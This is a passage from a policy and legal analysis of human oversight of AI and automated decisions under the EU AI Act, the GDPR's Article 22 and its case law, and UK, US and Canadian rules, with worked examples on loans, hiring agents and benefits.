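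The remedy in AESIA's pump example may miss the failure that AESIA uses to show why oversight matters. In the example, a sensor fails, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor's review. The remedy is for a doctor to check each dose against the blood values that the system has collected. If the faulty sensor reports a high but believable blood sugar level, the doctor sees the same false reading as the system and approves the same wrong dose. The errors in AESIA's forced-error example are easier to catch because the values are visibly abnormal. To catch a believable false reading, the doctor would need information from another source, such as a separate blood test. Human reviewers can correct a system's reasoning, but they are much less able to catch bad data when the system is their only source.

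Speed also limits human oversight. Automated insulin pumps already in use adjust delivery every few minutes, and no doctor could approve each adjustment for every patient. AESIA's guide avoids this difficulty by using a hypothetical pump that waits for a doctor's approval. The guide accepts that intervening in every action is often impossible at high volume, but still prefers a human in the loop "even if the volume of actions is high". It lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy and asks the provider for the technical means. A hospital would therefore decide whether a doctor approves each dose, but only from the options the manufacturer provides.

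### New dates, and systems that never have to comply

High-risk systems come under the Act by two routes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring, exam scoring, CV-sorting and remote biometric identification as examples. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and covers AI that is a safety component of such a product or is itself the product. The benefits system would take the first route and the insulin pump the second, so the Digital Omnibus gives them different dates:

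| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The new dates apply to Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27. In the recitals, the European Union says it delayed them mainly because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Companies therefore faced a heavier burden than expected. European Parliament Research notes that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

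In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The most obvious objection to the delay is that people affected by these systems go without the Act's protection for another year or more, even though banks, employers and benefits offices already use them.

The official reasons also justify some parts of the delay better than others. A manufacturer that needs an outside body to assess its product can do little until a country appoints one. A provider can fairly say that it is hard to design a system to be "effectively overseen" without a standard. But a bank does not need a technical standard to choose a competent officer, give that officer the authority to overrule a score and write down who is responsible. AESIA wrote a usable guide to Article 14 without such a standard. The EU could have let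 some of the deployers' duties start on time instead of postponing them all.

The rule on existing systems may matter more in the long run than the dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union has now clarified that this exemption applies to the type and model, not to each individual copy. If the software company lawfully sells its credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged system to other banks in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption has no end date for private users, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

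This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make oversight easier. The strength of the incentive depends on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often, so if regulators count a new model or a new kind of data as significant, most products will soon lose the exemption.

The Digital Omnibus also narrows Article 14 for some products. It exempts AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements and instructs the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products under Annex I, such as insulin pumps, the Commission may limit Article 14 and other requirements where the product's own law already protects people at least as well. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

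### What a breach could cost

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for most breaches of providers' and deployers' duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The maximum fine for giving false or incomplete information to an authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

Small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower, and the Digital Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of up to €3 million for poor oversight design, instead of €15 million.

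These fines leave two gaps in the enforcement of oversight. They cover breaches of providers' duties, including those in Article 14, and of deployers' duties under Article 26, but not of the duty to assess the impact on rights under Article 27, for which each member state must set its own penalties. Member states also decide how far to fine public authorities, so a benefits office that lets software refuse claims without real supervision might face a corrective order but no fine, depending on the country.

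### Agents that act faster than people can review

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose an employer tells an agent to read 4,000 job applications, rank them, and email a rejection to everyone outside the top 50. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Article 14 would apply. If the agent sends 40 rejections a minute and a recruiter takes two minutes to check each file, the employer would need 80 recruiters to approve every rejection without slowing the agent down.

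On one reading, Article 14 allows the employer to let the agent run without prior approval, which the article requires only for biometric identification. Oversight measures need only be commensurate with the system's risk, autonomy and context, and the abilities given to human overseers need only be "appropriate and proportionate". Continuous monitoring, alerts and a stop button could be enough.

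The same words can be read more strictly. If measures must match the level of autonomy, a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight. Overseers must also be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", which means little if they learn of each situation only after it is over. On this view, an agent that nobody can follow does not meet the design requirement in Article 14(1), and the provider has to slow it down or restrict it.

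The text supports the permissive reading on whether approval is needed and the stricter one on whether the overseer needs a real chance to intervene. Which reading applies in a given case depends on how long the overseer takes to react and whether the harm can be undone. A fast agent can do a lot of damage before the overseer stops it. If the recruiter needs five minutes to notice an alert and press stop, the agent will have sent another 200 rejections. If the emails instead wait in an outbox until the next morning, the recruiter has a whole evening to find the fault and can cancel all 3,950 with one click.

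A provider could therefore let the agent read and rank at full speed but require human review before any step that reaches an applicant or is hard to reverse. People can keep up with the agent at that point. However, the recruiter will probably check only the 50 names on the shortlist and miss the wrongly rejected candidates among the 3,950 below it. The employer would also have to sample the rejections or have the system flag unusual ones.

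Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how capable it is. An employer who turns one into a hiring tool can become the provider of a high-risk system and owe the design duties in Article 14, but probably can't redesign the agent. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to help by handing over documentation, explaining known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, and AI companies are likely to include this in their terms. The employer could still cite a separate rule that requires suppliers of AI systems and models to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider of a high-risk system needs.

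Supervision is also split between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office generally supervises an agent when the same company or corporate group makes both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities still supervise an outside employer that uses the agent. The AI Office can order access to a system, appoint outside auditors and fine companies for breaching any provision that applies to them. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with an order. If a hiring agent went wrong, the AI Office might examine whether its maker had built in a usable way to stop it, while a national authority examined whether anyone at the employer was monitoring it.

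AESIA usually prefers a human in the loop, which would rule out the unattended rejections, but that preference is not binding. The standard's drafters have at least recognised the problem, as DIN's contents list includes a heading on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The heading does not settle whether a system too fast for its overseers may run with other safeguards or must slow down.

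## When can a person demand human review of an automated decision?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a borrower who is refused a loan can demand human review if software alone made the decision, the decision seriously affects her, and the bank justifies the automation by a contract or her consent. The right does not apply if a person had a real part in the decision, so its scope depends heavily on what counts as a real part. Article 14 of the AI Act gives her no such right, because it sets requirements for how companies design their systems.

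### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the refusal of an online loan application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The rule applies whether the decision is made by a neural network or by one line of code that refuses everyone earning less than €1,500 a month.

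The GDPR allows such decisions in three situations:

- *Contract*: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- *Law*: EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- *Consent*: the person has explicitly agreed.

If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

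An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include human review.

The right to human review therefore applies only when the automated decision was lawful. If no exception applies, the bank should not have let software decide, and the applicant can complain about that instead. If a loan officer refused her after properly considering her file, Article 22 does not entitle her to review by a second officer, even if the first judged poorly.

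### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts. One lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

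The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision. In December 2023, the Court ruled in case C-634/21 that it is if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refused loan in almost every case.

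The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The judgment also settled an old dispute by treating Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. A credit agency whose scores lenders rely on this heavily therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law on scoring provided one.

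The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score is clearly covered, while one that refuses 60 and can show why it accepted the other 40 probably isn't. Cases in between will be hard for applicants to argue because only the bank has the figures.

### What explanation the company owes

The second leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the check worked. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the check's logic, and that ruling became final. But the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company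 had already disclosed enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR, which covers access to personal data, lets people demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach an automated decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computing step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court, the right is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision.

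That is a modest standard, but it can help an applicant work out which entry on her record to dispute. The company chooses which variation to report, however, and could pick one in something she cannot change, such as her age.

The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much of the disputed information, if any, the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule.

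### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank, as deployer, of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

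Article 86 applies to decisions taken *on the basis of* a system's output, even if the software did not decide alone. A bank whose officers properly consider every file is outside Article 22 but would still owe an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for many wholly automated refusals.

It does not give anyone a right to human review. An applicant could learn that the refusal was based mostly on the score and still be unable to demand that a person review the decision.

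It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is outside that chapter. This suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

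The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right. They can demand human intervention, including a review of the credit assessment and the decision, whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. EU law gives rejected job applicants no general right of this kind.

### One refused loan, from score to challenge

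Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank's scoring system gives her 540 points, below the cut-off of 560, and the refusal arrives within seconds. The system has counted a debt she repaid two years ago.

1. *Before the decision.* The bank's privacy notice must already have told her that it takes such decisions automatically, how the process works in outline and what the consequences may be.
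2. *The refusal.* Under the consumer credit directive, the bank must tell her without delay that it has refused her, that the assessment was automated, and how she can obtain a human assessment and contest the result.
3. *The request for information.* She asks for her data and an explanation. The bank normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. It must show her the data it holds on her, including the old debt, and explain how it used them. An adequate answer might be that she would have scored 585 without the debt.
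4. *The challenge.* She sends the receipt, asks the bank to correct its records and contests the refusal. Someone at the bank must now reconsider, with the authority and competence to change the outcome. That person has to take account of everything relevant, including the receipt.
5. *A second refusal.* Article 22 guarantees her reconsideration but not a loan. If she thinks the review was a sham, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The authority can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

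The software company that built the model owes her none of this, provided it only sold the software and the bank decides how to use her data. Her position changes if the score came from a credit agency, or if a loan officer took a real part in the decision:

| How the bank refused her | Who must reconsider | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own software decided alone | The bank, under Article 22 if it relies on contract or consent, and under the credit directive | The bank |
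| It followed a credit agency's score almost automatically | The agency for the score, if it relies on contract or consent; the bank for the loan, under the credit directive | The agency for the score, the bank for its use of it |
| An officer weighed the score with other evidence | Nobody under Article 22; the bank under the credit directive | The bank, under the credit directive and, once it applies, Article 86 |

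When an agency supplies the credit score, a loan applicant may have to challenge both the agency and the bank. A reviewer at the agency can correct the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its reviewer may not know why the score was low.

### Can a nominal reviewer take a decision outside the rule?

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by employing someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. That click might seem enough to make the decision no longer solely automated, in which case the applicant would lose her right to have another person review it.

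Regulators do not accept merely clicking to approve a decision as human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a tool that the Dutch data protection authority put out for consultation in March 2025, quotes guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under those guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The tool adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other facts matter. The Court took a similar approach in the SCHUFA judgment, looking at how much the score weighed in practice even though lenders formally made the final decision.

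In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in England, introduced HART, an algorithm that rated suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. According to the EDPS's report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the algorithm. The EDPS's presumption of automation is meant for cases like this one, where a recommendation can become a decision, and not for every system that makes recommendations.

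Review procedures can also push reviewers towards agreeing with the system. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. If a loan officer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write half a page to reverse it, a busy officer will reverse very few refusals.

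The EDPS checklist of May 2026 and the Dutch tool turn the regulators' answer into tests of how reviewers work:

- *Authority.* In addition to written authority to override, the EDPS looks for a procedure that settles disagreements between a person and a system with high confidence in its output. The AP asks in which ways reviewers can go against the algorithm.
- *Information.* The AP asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can disregard, complement or correct its data. The EDPS wants them to see a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision, along with a score showing how confident the system is.
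- *Time.* Alongside workload quotas, the EDPS checks for realistic deadlines, no other duties during oversight and breaks after especially demanding decisions. The Dutch tool has sections on timing and workload too.
- *Competence.* Under the EDPS checklist, reviewers should be qualified in the field concerned and train on known failures of the system. The organisation should also test from time to time how they decide without the system's help.
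- *Records.* The EDPS expects override logs, measurements of reaction times, and figures on how often operators disagree with one another. For high-stakes decisions, it wants more than one person to check independently.

The AP's examples show why reviewers need information. An algorithm may flag an unusually large amount as possible fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, which a person would quickly recognise. It may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who sees only the flag cannot correct either mistake. In another example, reviewers lack real authority because their employer, an intermediary that handles insurance claims, instructs them not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

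None of these texts sets a legal test for banks. The EDPS wrote its checklist for the EU's own institutions and states that its 2025 report offers no legal interpretation. DLA Piper still recommends the checklist to companies, including banks that assess creditworthiness. The AP wrote its tool for data protection officers, organisations that use algorithms, and people who design or carry out reviews. It stresses that the tool is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. The AP's view matters more to a Dutch bank than the EDPS's because the AP enforces the GDPR against companies in the Netherlands.

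The answer to the problem of the nominal reviewer is convincing in principle but hard for an outsider to apply. A refused applicant sees only a sentence such as "our team has reviewed your application". Override rates don't establish whether the review was more than nominal either. DLA Piper points out that very few overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much.

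Testing reviewers without the system, as the EDPS suggests, could show which of these two explanations is right. Suppose a bank gives its officers 200 old files without the scores, and they disagree with the system on 30 of them. If similar officers who can see the scores disagree on only one or two, they are probably following the scores. The bank would have to run this test itself, or an authority would have to demand it. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a bank with no evidence of how its officers decide would be in a weak position during an investigation.

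### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a second Digital Omnibus, which covers data and privacy and, unlike the Digital Omnibus on AI, is not yet law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

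The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted that change. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April 2026, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition as an individual right. EDRi had welcomed an earlier Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged.

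But the compromise would make the contract exception easier to use. Under the existing European guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A borrower can therefore argue that the bank could have asked an officer to decide. In a draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) included a recital that would defeat this argument, because an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. The organisation would only have to choose the least intrusive of the equally effective automated methods.

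This would make it harder for the refused borrower to argue that the bank should never have automated the decision, but she would keep her right to human intervention afterwards. Whether that is a fair exchange depends largely on how good the later review is, and many people entitled to one may never ask for it.

Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament should settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The present Article 22 of the GDPR applies until the two sides agree on a final text.

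### How the UK rule differs

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

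A British bank that automatically refuses an applicant can usually rely on an ordinary legal ground for using personal data. It no longer needs to show that the refusal is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the applicant consented. The stricter rules now apply mainly to sensitive data. But for every significant decision it automates, the bank must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result.

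UK law therefore places fewer limits than EU law on when a bank may automate a decision, but its right to human review is broader in one respect. The EU right to human intervention covers only decisions based on contract or consent, whereas the UK safeguards apply whatever legal ground the bank uses.

The UK statute also covers reviewers who are involved in name only. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts into law a test that EU regulators derive from guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. A minister can tighten or loosen the test without a new act by making regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts because it came after the UK left the EU,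 but they may take it into account.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft says reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The people who designed the system do not count as involved in a loan decision, for example, because they finished their work before anyone applied.

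Because of that last point, a bank cannot rely on the argument that its experts exercised their judgement when they set the cut-off at 560 and that the software merely applied it. The ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 also reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

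## What do governments outside the EU expect of AI oversight?

The United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Singapore and South Korea all want people to supervise AI systems, but they use different instruments. The UK has principles for its existing regulators, the US and Canada have instructions to their own departments, Singapore has voluntary guidance, and South Korea has a statute. Only South Korea's statute places a general duty of human oversight on private companies. Canada's directive still covers a system once an official signs off its output, while the US memorandum leaves agencies room to decide that such a system is not covered.

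### Five British principles and no new law

The British government set out its approach in a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Regulators are to apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

- *Safety, security and robustness*: systems should work reliably, and the organisations responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- *Appropriate transparency and explainability*: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
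- *Fairness*: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- *Accountability and governance*: organisations should oversee their AI effectively and make clear who answers for it.
- *Contestability and redress*: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Human oversight is not a separate principle. The accountability principle comes closest to covering it, but a bank could satisfy that principle with a committee that never sees an individual loan. The contestability principle is weaker than it sounds, because the government said that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. A borrower who is refused a loan has to use existing routes, such as the financial ombudsman or, if no human was meaningfully involved, the safeguards in data protection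 law.

The UK government gave the job of overseeing AI to existing regulators because it thought its risks depend on how people use it. The financial regulator already understands lending, for example, and the medicines regulator understands insulin pumps. Ministers also feared that a new statute would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology and would burden small firms. They considered a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but put it off.

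This approach works best in fields that have a strong regulator. Recruitment has no regulator of its own, so a rejected job applicant may have to choose between the equality body and the data protection authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, raised this objection in 2023, and the white paper does not adequately address it.

There is some evidence that public bodies have acted on the policy, but little about its effect on the people concerned. At the government's request, the main regulators published plans in 2024 for applying the principles. Central government departments must publish records of their significant algorithmic tools, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 such records in January 2025.

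### What US agencies must do with "high-impact" AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) tells US federal agencies to use more AI and to follow seven minimum practices for its riskier uses. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies. His memorandum, known as M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. The White House list of memoranda showed no successor up to late June 2026, and the government's personnel office still treated M-25-21 as controlling in August.

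Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to credit, housing, employment or government services. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding on federal loans and benefits, screening job applicants, diagnosing patients and forecasting crime.

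Suppose a federal agency uses software to assess applications for housing loans. If the use is high-impact, the agency must:

1. test the system before launch, in a way that reflects real-world conditions. If the vendor withholds the code, the agency can feed the system test cases and study the answers;
2. complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk;
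3. monitor the system for errors and harm, with periodic human review where feasible;
4. train and assess the people who operate it, with training specific to that system;
5. ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

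The fifth practice, on oversight, is the vaguest. It doesn't require an official to approve each loan, and according to a footnote, an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve its action. The practice on appeals would help a refused applicant more, but the agency decides when an appeal is appropriate and can use an existing process. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the applicant could not sue the agency merely for ignoring it.

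Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system, but the memorandum allows several exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system by stating in writing that it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must confirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

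### Does an official's review take a system out of the rules?

An agency needs no waiver if it concludes that the system is not high-impact. The usual argument is that an official makes the decision, so the AI output is not the principal basis for it. M-25-21 does not settle whether this argument holds. It says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result.

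*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies the test to job applications. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, headed by Scott Kupor, wrote the guidance in consultation with OMB. Suppose an AI tool summarises each applicant's documents and compares them with the minimum qualifications. In OPM's view, the tool is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and decides on that basis, because the justification for the decision then comes from the official's review.

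Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". The agency must treat the tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the record, or if an official who rejects an application restates the AI's reasons in writing without checking them against the application. European regulators treat nominal reviewers similarly under Article 22 of the GDPR.

It is hard to tell whether the officials really are independent. Several of the seven practices would help, particularly monitoring and the assessment of operators, but an agency that has classified its tool as not high-impact no longer has to follow them. OPM partly fills the gap. For CV screening, it expects sampling and quality checks, with particular attention to outputs that would remove someone from consideration, and every hiring action must remain open to audit. An agency could still go a long time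 believing in good faith, but wrongly, that its officials are independent.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part of them. Anex-Ries said that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets the job and still be exempt from the minimum practices. OPM would presumably reply that many agencies were too cautious. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that they had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. But OPM itself reminds agencies that they may still use a tool labeled high-impact, so excessive caution mostly adds paperwork and delay.

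### What the US inventories reveal

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires information on waivers. The combined 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise came from better reporting. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

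GovExec (2026) reported 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. The Biden administration's equivalent categories made up roughly 16% in 2024, but the change in definition and NASA's research projects make the two shares hard to compare. The number of uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out, 110, is more informative. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the "principal basis" test as their reason. She called that definition extremely narrow.

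Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories or removed the high-impact label. Removing the label may be an honest correction, but it also ends the duty to comply. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler argued that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

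The inventories are therefore good evidence that agencies report their AI systems, but much weaker evidence that agencies supervise those systems well. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of the high-impact uses, described its safeguards in less detail in 2025 than the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also calls for better inventories.

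### NIST's voluntary framework

M-25-21 covers the federal government's own AI. For everyone else, the best-known federal text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published in January 2023. Its use is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (set policies and responsibilities), *map* (understand the system and its setting), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (act on them).

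Oversight appears in all four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation defines who does what when people and AI work together. Under *map*, it defines, assesses and documents its process for human oversight. Under *measure*, it gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. Under *manage*, it assigns responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

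Like HUDERIA, the framework lets its users choose the form of oversight, and it does not set a level of risk at which a person must decide. An auditor could use it to check that a bank has an oversight process and follows it, but would need other criteria to judge whether the process is good enough. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not for changes to the parts on oversight.

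### How Canada turns a questionnaire into a duty

Canada's approach is close to the one Friedler prefers. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer.

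The duties depend on a score from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (what it has done to reduce the risk), first when design begins and again before launch. The risk answers add up to a raw score out of 169. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the 77 available points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

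Suppose a department builds software that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. With invented scores, the risk part might look like this:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw score** | **65** | **169** | **93** |

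A score of 93 out of 169 is 55%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), the deduction lowers its score to about 79, or 47%, and the system falls to Level II. If it earns 61 points (79.2%), there is no deduction and the system stays at Level III.

That one point matters a great deal, because it decides whether a human has to make the final decision. The table gives the main requirements in the April 2023 text of Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

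| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | Published for common results | Given to the person with each refusal | Given to the person with each refusal | Given to the person with each refusal |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | Human intervention during the process, and a human final decision | Human intervention during the process, and a human final decision |
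| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that issued the directive. A department can instead satisfy peer review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. An individual explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. The department must also tell the person about any available way to challenge the decision, but the directive does not create a new appeal.

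The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Under the assessment guidance of May 2026, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

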